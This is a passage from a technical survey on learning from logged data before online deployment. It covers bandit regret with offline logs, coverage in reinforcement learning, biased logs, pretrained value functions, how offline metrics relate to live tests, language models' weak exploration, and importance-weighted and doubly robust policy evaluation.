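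Logged data from a single price is least useful when that price is close to the best one. The data gives one point on the demand line, and the seller needs a second point to find the slope. If the logged price is far from the best one, the seller can get that second point by selling near the best price, which loses little revenue. If the two prices are close, the seller has to move away from both to learn the slope, and loses revenue by doing so.

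Varied prices in the log remove this problem because the slope can then be estimated directly. When the logged prices have a standard deviation of 0.1, 100,000 records reduce the regret in the last column from 100 to about 9. The algorithm that achieves these rates uses optimism and doesn't need g as an input.

### When the log covers one good policy

Logged records of the best action are more useful than records of other actions to a learner that doesn't explore. As shown earlier, a greedy choice loses at most the model's error on the best action plus its error on the chosen action. New records correct the error on the chosen action because the learner keeps taking it. If that isn't the best action, only the log can correct the error on the best one.

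Suppose a log gives a precise 60% success rate for one action and has no data on another, which succeeds 50% of the time. A greedy learner that tries the second action once will drop it when its average falls below 60%. This takes at most six tries on average, so the expected regret is at most 0.6 over any horizon. But if the second action is the better one, the greedy learner can abandon it for good, and it can't tell from the log which case applies. *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 paper on linear problems, formally distinguishes learning a good policy from verifying that it is good.

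Hybrid reinforcement learning uses the same division of labour in problems with many steps. *Hybrid RL* (2022) proposes Hy-Q, which repeatedly runs its current greedy policy, adds the new records to the log and refits its value function to all the data by fitted Q-iteration. The log starts with as many records per step as there are rounds, so new data never outnumber the original data. Hy-Q's guarantee requires the log to cover one good policy, whereas purely offline fitted Q-iteration needs it to cover all policies. The guarantee still relies on Bellman completeness and a limit on how much the states visited vary between policies.

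In the lock that needs 20 correct presses, a log of successful attempts determines the value of every correct press. If the model overestimates the value of the wrong buttons, each failed attempt corrects one of those estimates, so the learner fails at most 20 times.

Tan and Xu (2026), in *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters*, calculate how large such a log has to be when the learner can't observe the state fully. Their algorithm normally takes some random actions and has regret of order T^(3/4). With N logged runs, a version that never explores has regret of order

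√T + c × T/√N,

where c measures how much larger a model's error can be on the best policy's runs than on the logged ones. If N is at least c²T, the total is of order √T. For c = 5 and 10,000 rounds, that means 250,000 runs. The rate leaves out errors from approximate planning, which grow in proportion to T unless the learner spends more computation. It also relies on strong mixing, meaning that every action in every state has some minimum chance of leading to the same set of next states. Mixing makes states easy to cover, so the log mainly has to cover actions.

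### When exploration can replace the log

A learner can sometimes do without a log if a good one could exist. Coverability, the coefficient of the best possible log, was at most 4 for the lock. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that, at each step, coverability equals the sum over state-action pairs of the highest probability with which any policy reaches that pair. For each of the four pairs in the lock, some policy reaches it with certainty, so the sum is 4.

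The proof that low coverability limits exploration works by bounding the number of visits to unfamiliar pairs. Let μ be the ideal log and C its coefficient. A pair is unfamiliar until the learner's past policies have visited it with a total probability of C × μ(pair). No policy visits a pair with probability above C × μ(pair), so the visits made while a pair is unfamiliar add up to at most 2C × μ(pair). Summed over all pairs, this is at most 2C, or eight episodes per step for the lock. Once the pairs are familiar, the learner's own data cover whatever policy it tries next.

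Under Bellman completeness, an optimistic learner then has regret that grows like √T times the square root of coverability and other factors, without needing to know μ. A log still helps if it lets the learner avoid early failures. *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning*, a 2023 paper on problems with finitely many states, uses the log to cover some of the states and actions a good policy visits and online exploration to cover the rest.

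### When the log comes from somewhere else

All of these savings assume that the log and the new decisions come from the same environment. Cheung and Lyu consider a company that launches a product in Singapore and has sales data from the US. They ask whether a learner can benefit from the log when the two markets match and still do as well as UCB when they don't.

No learner can both save regret when the new market matches the log and keep UCB's guarantee when it doesn't. Suppose the US log shows that A sells better than B. To save regret in a matching market, the learner must try B much less often than UCB would. If B is better in Singapore, the learner will then detect this too late. Suppose the gap between A and B in the matching market is T^(−1/4). A learner that beats UCB there by any fixed power of T has regret of order at least T^(3/4) in some market with the same log, compared with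 about √T for UCB. Even an infinite log doesn't help, because it contains no information about how the markets differ.

The learner therefore needs a bound V on the bias, the difference between an action's average reward in the log and its average reward online. Like the limit on hidden confounding, V has to come from outside the log. Cheung and Lyu's algorithm, MIN-UCB, computes two upper bounds on each action's average online reward. The first uses only online records, and the second pools both sources and adds V times the log's share of the records. Both bounds are valid, so the algorithm uses the lower one.

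The saving depends on the direction of the bias as well as on V. Here are the savings from 1,000 logged records of an action that is truly 0.1 worse than the best, before constants:

| V | What the log shows for the action | Regret saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The correct average | 100 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 too low | 100 |
| 0.05 | The correct average | 25 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 too high | 0 |

A log that underrates a bad action makes it easier to rule out. In the worst case, the regret is of order

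min( √(KT), T × (1/√τ + V) ),

with K actions and τ as before. A larger log shrinks 1/√τ but not V. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the log can improve on the online rate only if V is below about 0.03.

In simulations with four actions, MIN-UCB did well when V was small and matched ordinary UCB when V was large. Policies that always pooled the data were less reliable.

### Different dynamics

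*Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (Zhang and Sinclair, 2026) extends the "minimum of two" bound to problems with several steps. In a linear mixture MDP, the next-state probabilities are weighted sums of d known functions, with unknown weights. V now bounds the distance between the old and new weights. The algorithm keeps one set of plausible weights from online data and another from all the data, and plans optimistically using only the weights that are in both sets. Its regret is never of higher order than that of the online-only version.

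The sufficient conditions for a real improvement are strict. Let τ now measure how much information a logged episode gives about the weights in the direction the log covers worst. For 1,000 online episodes of three steps, with d = 5, weights of length up to 10 and τ = 0.1, the conditions require about 270,000 logged episodes and a V of at most 0.0003, ignoring constants. The largest allowed V is proportional to τ, so the environments can differ more when the log is more varied.

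Their simulation suggests that these conditions are far from necessary. It had five states, ten actions and 4,000 online episodes of three steps, and the next-state probabilities in the logged and online environments differed by at most 0.05 in total. The algorithm began to beat online-only learning with about 1,000 logged episodes, whereas the theory's condition on log size requires about nine million, ignoring constant factors. When the environments differed a lot, a method that simply merged the logged and online data did much worse than online-only learning.

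Covering one good policy is no longer enough if that policy is good only in the old environment. Zhang and Sinclair give an example with three actions. Online, over T rounds, their average rewards are 0.5, 0.5 − 1/√T and slightly below 0.5. In the old environment the third action was the best, with an average reward slightly above 0.5, so the log contains only that action. The log covers the old environment's best policy perfectly but has no data on the first two actions, so the learner still has regret of order √T. A log of only the best online action wouldn't help an exploring learner much either, for the reason given at the start of the section.

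### Starting from a pretrained value function

Often a team has only a value function trained on the log, not the log itself. *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation* (Li and Zhang, 2026) proves that even an accurate value function may not help. It constructs linear problems where the pretrained values are within ζH of the optimal ones everywhere, where H is the number of steps, yet any algorithm still needs on the order of H³d²/ε² episodes to bring its average loss down to ε. The best methods that start from scratch need the same order of episodes.

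The theorem applies when ε is below a constant times ζH. With H = 10 and ζ = 0.01, the pretrained values are within 0.1 of the truth on a scale of 0 to 10. They may give the learner a good first policy, but reducing the policy's loss well below 0.1 can be as hard as it would be without them.

Pretraining helps if its errors are rare and large. Li and Zhang assume that each pretrained value is either exactly right or wrong by at least β, and that no policy meets a wrong value with probability above ρ at any step. Their algorithm keeps an upper and a lower bound on each optimal value. Once both are within β/2 of the pretrained value, that value can't be wrong, so the algorithm adopts it. Until then, it uses the upper bound, as an ordinary optimistic learner would.

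Compared with the bound for learning from scratch, the number of episodes shrinks to a fraction of about

min( ε/β + ρ, 1 ).

With β = 0.5, ρ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, that is 15%. The assumption suits a network that is accurate where the log has data and badly wrong elsewhere, but no real network is exactly right anywhere. If the values it is supposed to get right are off by up to 0.01, the bound rises by about 0.1 per episode with ten-step episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, and this increase doesn't shrink with time. The algorithm also needs the value of β. In a simulated linear problem that fitted the theory, it had 15.6% lower regret than the same kind of learner without pretrained values. On AntMaze, a set of tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze, a neural-network version scored at least as well as the methods it was compared with.

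### Why performance often drops at first

A pretrained policy often gets worse before it improves when training continues online. One cause is a mismatch in the scale of its value estimates. Many offline methods deliberately lower the estimates for unfamiliar actions, which can lower other estimates too.

For example, suppose a good action is worth 0.6 and a worse one 0.4, but pretraining estimates them at 0.3 and 0.2. A few online trials of the worse action raise its estimate to the correct 0.4. The policy then chooses it and loses 0.2 per decision until it tries the good action again. Cal-QL (Nakamoto et al., 2023) stops the penalty from pushing values below what the behaviour policy earned. If the behaviour policy earned 0.5, the good action's estimate stays at 0.5 or above, and trials of the worse one don't change the choice. Cal-QL beat earlier methods on nine of the eleven fine-tuning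 tasks in its paper.

Exploration causes an initial drop in reward even when the value estimates are on the right scale. Suppose a log has 1,000 records of each of nine actions, all averaging 0.6, and one record of a tenth, whose true average is 0.2. With confidence intervals set for 1,000 rounds, UCB takes the tenth action for about the first 33 rounds, for a regret of about 13. That loss is small over 1,000 rounds, but a policy replaced after 30 would have taken the worst action almost every time. A pessimistic rule avoids this drop, but it might never try the tenth action, even if that action were the best.

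*Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* presents an algorithm, OTO, that switches between the two rules. Like Conservative UCB, it keeps a budget. It sets a minimum reward per round, equal to the highest lower confidence bound in the log minus an allowance. Each cautious round adds the allowance to the budget, and each exploratory round changes the budget by the action's lower bound minus the minimum. Unlike Conservative UCB, OTO also counts the allowances it would collect if all the remaining rounds were cautious, so it can explore immediately when the horizon is long.

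With OTO's main setting, α, at 1, the budget in this example is about 0.18 per round. The first trial of the tenth action needs at least 2.2, because the interval for a single record is very wide and OTO doesn't cut it off at zero. If there are only ten rounds, the other nine rounds provide just 1.6, so OTO never tries the action. Over 1,000 rounds, the budget totals about 180, which is enough for all 33 trials.

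The paper proves that OTO does nearly as well as the pessimistic rule against the behaviour policy, and as well as UCB against the best action apart from an added regret term. That term grows with the horizon only through logarithmic factors, but here its bound is about 10,700, which is uninformative for 1,000 rounds. If the horizon is unknown, OTO starts with a short assumed horizon and doubles it whenever it runs out.

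*Bayesian Design Principles for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues for Thompson sampling instead of a switch. It claims that optimistic learners waste what they learned from the log and suddenly perform worse, while pessimistic ones improve slowly. In the ten-action example, Thompson sampling with a uniform prior would try the tenth action in about 14% of early rounds if the log's one record of that action was a failure, or about 61% if it was a success. The theoretical argument concerns regret averaged over a prior, so it is weaker for a team whose prior is wrong.

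## How well do offline scores predict online results in practice?

The bounds in the earlier sections are often too loose to show whether a particular model will do well after deployment. In the simulations with news headlines and with censored demand, lower prediction loss tended to go with lower regret, but the researchers had chosen both the logging policy and the future tasks. Companies with live traffic can test this relationship directly by ranking models on an offline score and then comparing them on real users.

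### Offline metrics and live tests

Some of the closest agreement comes from product search. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, compared 36 offline metrics with online experiments. The metrics agreed with the online results on which of two ranking models was better up to 97% of the time, though this figure doesn't measure whether they agreed on how much better.

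How well offline scores predict online results also depends on which online result matters. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (Wilm and Normann, 2025) reports a live test at OTTO, a German online shop. The test used one recommender trained with an adjustable balance between predicting clicks and predicting orders. For two weeks in 2024, the recommender ran at five settings, each for a random fifth of users. The test collected about 26.5 million impressions.

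One offline metric was Recall@20, the share of clicks in the test data where the clicked product was among the model's top 20 suggestions. A 1% increase in Recall@20 went with a 0.9% increase in the click-through rate but a 0.2% fall in the share of clicks that led to an order. A second metric, the share of correctly suggested products that customers ordered, predicted the right direction of change in the share of clicks that led to an order, though with a wide margin of error. The two metrics multiplied together predicted units sold, and the settings with higher recall sold more units overall. All five settings came from one model, so the test measures a trade-off between two objectives rather than comparing different models.

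The travel site Booking.com estimates the value of its models in randomised trials. *150 successful machine learning models* (2019) reports that a model that scores better offline does not necessarily bring in more business. Predictions may already be adding all the value they can, or a model may predict clicks better without producing more bookings. The old and new models may also agree about most customers. If they agree on 90% of customers, a 5% improvement among the rest raises the total by only about 0.5%.

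A metric can predict live results better if it accounts for how the company uses the predictions. Chapelle, in *Offline Evaluation of Response Prediction in Online Advertising Auctions*, tested such a metric for companies that bid for advertising space, and it correlated better with A/B test results than standard prediction metrics did. Suppose showing an advert is worth 0.50 to a bidder, but its model predicts 0.60, so it bids 0.60 in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. If the best rival bids 0.20, the error costs nothing, because the bidder would have won at the same price with a bid of 0.50. If the best rival bids 0.55, the bidder wins but pays 0.05 more than the advert is worth to it, even though the squared error of the prediction is the same.

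### Objective mismatch

Model-based reinforcement learning has the same problem, which Nathan Lambert and colleagues named objective mismatch in 2020. Developers train a dynamics model to predict the next state, but use it to choose actions that earn reward. In simulated control tasks, the team found that a model's one-step likelihood was often a poor predictor of the reward earned by a controller that planned with it. They could also make control much worse by altering a model in ways that hardly changed its likelihood.

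The mismatch arises because the training loss weights every logged transition equally, while the plan may depend on only a few of them. In the earlier example of the machine that can break down, two models had the same one-step error, but only the one that left out breakdowns overestimated the total reward.

The selection effect adds to the problem, because a planner searches for the actions that score best in the model. Developers of tutoring software face this risk when they tune a teaching policy on simulated students. Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026) warn in *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data* that such policies can overfit the simulated students and fail with real ones, so they learn policies from tutoring logs without a simulator.

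### Learning which predictor to trust

Different models often do well on different cases, so a team might train a selector to choose a model for each case. Crosse, Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Selectors Cannot Beat the Best Single Model*, tried this on records from the online course platform edX. Five models used 14 days of a student's activity to predict whether the student would be inactive for the next 14, and the selector chose one of the five predictions.

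An ideal selector, which picks a correct prediction whenever any model makes one, beat the best single model by an average of 9.7 percentage points across 16 combinations of time windows. With the 14-day windows, the ideal selector was right for 82.5% of students, the best single model for 76.2%, and the learned selectors for 74.3% to 75.3%.

Crosse and colleagues then tested several explanations:

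- A better learning algorithm did not help. Adding a pessimistic penalty to a value-based selector raised its agreement with the ideal choice from 36% to about 51%, but its accuracy rose by one point at most.
- Ties between models did not explain the result. In 78% of the training cases, at least two models were right, so missing the ideal choice often did no harm. But the selectors still picked a wrong model when a right one was available for 9% to 10% of students, compared with 6% for the best single model.
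- More data did not produce a lead. With ten times as many training cases, the selector that copied the ideal choices only drew level with the best single model.
- Differences between the training and test data were small overall but larger among similar students. They probably hurt somewhat, but a method that stays close to the training data did no worse than one that doesn't, so the researchers doubt that this was the main cause.

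The remaining explanation is that the recorded features don't show which model will be right for a student. On average, only 39% of the ten most similar students in the training data had the same ideal model as the student being matched.

Much of the 9.7-point gap may have been impossible for any selector to close, because the ideal selector chooses after the outcome is known. If two people guess coin tosses independently, at least one of them is right 75% of the time, but nobody could learn whom to trust on the next toss. The researchers also used the test results to identify the best single model. The copying selector was 0.6 to 0.9 points better on 2,000 test students than the model a team would have picked from the training data. All of these results come from held-out records, not a live trial.

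### Language models as bandit players

Language models predict text very well, so they are a natural test of whether predictive skill carries over to decisions. In the usual experiment, researchers prompt a model with a description of a bandit problem and the results so far, and the model chooses the next action.

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*. In their main problem, the best of five actions succeeded 60% of the time and the others 40%. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 never chose the best action again after the early rounds in more than 60% of its 500-round runs, much as a greedy policy does. The only combination of model and prompt that explored well was GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted that it should explore, listed the average reward of each action instead of the raw history, and told it to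 reason step by step.

Some of these failures happened because the models misread the data. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) gave models a finished history and asked only which action had the highest average reward. GPT-4 did worse as the history grew, while GPT-5-mini was right every time. But when the best action depended on the situation, the language models did worse than a simple linear regression, even on problems with nonlinear rewards. They were more useful when there was a huge set of possible actions, such as titles for a paper, and they could suggest a short list that an ordinary bandit algorithm could then test.

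Newer models interpret results much better than GPT-4 did, but are still poor at choosing what to try next. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) measured the two skills separately. One of four buttons lit up red 90% of the time, and the other three 50%. Players pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds without reward and then named the unusual one. The best possible strategy was right 67.8% of the time, while people and the best language models were right about 61%. Longer reasoning cut the loss from misreading the evidence by 10.9 percentage points on average, but the loss from pressing uninformative buttons by only 3.0. Every language model lost more from its choice of buttons than people did.

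The same weakness appears in more realistic tasks. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose batches of experiments from seven datasets with known results. The models beat the best statistical method on two datasets, but not on average. They mentioned exploration in their written reasoning 92% of the time, yet kept choosing candidates similar to those already in the prompt.

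Giving the model a tool that reported uncertainty closed about half of the gap between it and statistical methods that seek out uncertain options. Removing the past results from the prompt, so that the model could learn from them only through the tool, made its choices about as exploratory as those of Thompson sampling. This did not reliably improve the final results, perhaps because searching close to known good candidates works well on some of the datasets.

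A problem's wording can also lead a model to rely on a wrong prior instead of exploring. In *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026), three actions always gave rewards close to 75, 50 and 25, or exactly those amounts in the simplest version, where one trial of each is enough to identify the best. With random strings as labels, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did as well as UCB in that version, with a regret of 0.15 on a scale where 1 means always taking the worst action. The researchers then swapped meaningful labels so that the worst action sounded best. In a clothing recommendation task, Gemini's regret rose to 0.56, and the regrets of two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, rose to 0.86 and 0.91.

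Models show a similar pattern when choosing whom to give work to. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) found that GPT-5 explored more than two other models did, but often settled on one option almost immediately. None of these tests covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which may do better.

### Estimating a policy's value from the log

Before a live test, a team can estimate from the old policy's log how much a new policy would earn. Importance weighting, which generalises the inverse propensity weighting described earlier, counts each record in proportion to how much more often the new policy would take the logged action. For n records of a situation x, an action a and a reward r, with μ as the behaviour policy and π as the new one,

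w = π(a | x) / μ(a | x),

estimated value = (1/n) × Σ w × r.

Suppose a news site has a log of 100 visits and wants to know how many clicks it would get by showing two articles equally often:

| | Article A | Article B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in the log | 95% | 5% |
| Probability under the new policy | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of each record | 0.53 | 10 |
| Records | 95 | 5 |
| Clicks | 19 | 2 |

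The estimate is (0.53 × 19 + 10 × 2)/100, or 0.30 clicks per visit. One more click on B would have raised it to 0.40. The effective sample size measures this fragility:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

Here the effective sample size is 100²/526, or about 19, so the estimate is roughly as precise as one from 19 visits under the new policy. For a policy that always shows B, the effective sample size is 5, the number of records of B.

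A doubly robust estimate combines the weights with a model f of the rewards. It starts with the average reward that the model predicts for the new policy and then corrects it with the weighted errors on the log:

estimated value = average of f under π + (1/n) × Σ w × (r − f(x, a)).

If the model predicts 0.2 for A and 0.7 for B, the first part is 0.45. That implies 3.5 clicks across the five records of B, but there were only 2, so the correction is −10 × 1.5/100 = −0.15 and the estimate is again 0.30. Girard and colleagues explain that the method converges to the right answer if either the logging probabilities or the reward model is correct. The estimate is also less noisy when the model is good, because large weights then multiply small errors instead of whole rewards. For example, if orders are worth about 50 each, give or take 2, the weights multiply errors of about 2.

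None of these methods can evaluate an action that never appears in the log. Suppose the new policy shows A half the time and a new article, C, the other half. Basic importance weighting gives 0.10, as if C never got a click. A common variant that divides by the sum of the weights instead of n gives 0.20, as if C were as good as A. The doubly robust estimate uses the model's prediction for C, with no data to correct it.

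This problem shows up in the average weight, which should be close to 1 but is 0.5 here because the records represent only half of the new policy's choices. The effective sample size is 95, far higher than before, so it does not indicate the problem.

Girard and colleagues treat agreement between several estimators as a sign that the results are reliable. Agreement cannot reveal an error that all the estimators share, which can happen when past choices depended on something unrecorded, such as the severity of illness a doctor observed. The estimates can still be useful for ranking policies. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Counterfactual Methods in Dynamic Auction Environments* (2025) found that the estimates correctly predicted the direction of changes in earlier tests of payment policies.

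### Weights that multiply

In problems with several steps, the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. Suppose that the log takes every action with probability at least ε, and that a reward depends on the latest action and the m before it. In the worst case, the new policy always takes an action that the log takes with probability ε. The weight of one step is then 1/ε with probability ε and 0 otherwise. Its average is 1, as it should be, but its second moment (the average of its square) is ε × 1/ε² = 1/ε. If the logged choices are independent, the second moments multiply over the m + 1 steps and reach

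ε^(−(m+1)).

With ε = 0.1 and five steps, only one logged run in 100,000 takes the same actions as the new policy, so each matching run gets a weight of 100,000. A team would need several million runs to have even a few dozen that match. Value-based methods avoid multiplying importance weights across steps, but they need assumptions such as Bellman completeness.

### Choosing models by estimated value

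In the earlier example where A succeeds 60% of the time and B 20%, a model that predicted 0.7 for B had a squared error only about 1% worse than a perfect model's. Comparing the estimated values of always taking A and always taking B would probably catch the mistake. If the held-out log has ten records of B, B looks as good as A only if it succeeded at least six times, which has a probability below 1%.

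Comparing many policies brings back the selection effect, which a team can avoid by estimating the winner's value on fresh data. Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, do this repeatedly within one log. They fit a policy to the earlier records, evaluate it on the next ones and refit. This gives a confidence interval for how much the best policy in a class would improve on a baseline. If the top of that interval is below the cost of deployment, the new policy is not worth deploying.

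Their method allows the log to come from a bandit algorithm that tries poor actions less and less often, as long as the probability of choosing each action in round t stays above t^(−α) for some α below 1. They applied it to an experiment on job assistance for refugees in Jordan. Their estimates were mostly more cautious than the original ones but still supported personalised assistance for Syrian refugees.

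A policy can have low regret and still perform badly if the options it chooses from are weak. *Where Should Learning Live?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of adapting a language model that answers database questions, measuring each method's regret against the best option available to it. Choosing only among prompts gave lower regret than choosing among combinations of prompts and model parameters, but it led to more wrong answers because it excluded the stronger combinations.

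### Adding exploration and running small trials

Choosing a small share of the logged actions at random makes all of these estimates more reliable. If the news site shows 5% of visitors a random article out of ten, it will have at least about 5,000 records of each article after a million visits. If readers click on articles about 5% of the time, this measures each click rate with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. If a random article gets one click fewer per 100 visits than the usual choice, the site loses about 500 clicks. Randomisation also prevents hidden factors from influencing which article those visitors see, but the site must record the probability of each choice at the time.

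A staged trial then gives the new policy to a small random share of users and increases the share if the results are good. The comparison is fair even if the old log was confounded, because users are assigned at random. But small trials can miss small effects. To detect an increase in the click rate from 5% to 5.25% with 80% probability, a standard test at the 5% level needs about 120,000 visitors in each group.

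If the old and new policies would make the same choice for 90% of visitors, those visitors only add noise to the comparison. A site that can work out both policies' choices for every visitor can compare only the visitors for whom the choices differ, which takes about a tenth of the traffic. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) builds on this idea with importance-weighted estimators. These reduce the error substantially when the two policies are similar and do as well as the ordinary comparison when the policies don't overlap usefully. *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (2026) also chooses the probability of each action during the trial to make the final estimate as precise as possible.

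A short trial can also be misleading about a policy that keeps learning, because the policy's reward often drops at first. A cautious policy can pass a trial against the old policy even when neither takes a better available action.

| Check | Failures it can detect | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | Poor predictions for actions that are common in the log | Errors on rare actions, hidden demand, hidden reasons for past choices |
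| Importance-weighted and doubly robust estimates | A policy that earns less than its model predicts on logged actions | Missing actions, hidden reasons for past choices, changes since the log ended |
| Effective sample size | Too few relevant records | Missing actions |
| Average weight | Missing actions that the new policy would often take | Hidden reasons for past choices, wrong rewards |
| Random choices added to the log | Errors on the randomised actions, effects of hidden reasons | Actions left out of the randomisation, later changes |
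| Staged trial | Losses in average reward during the trial, whatever their cause | Slow or rare harm, better actions that neither policy takes |
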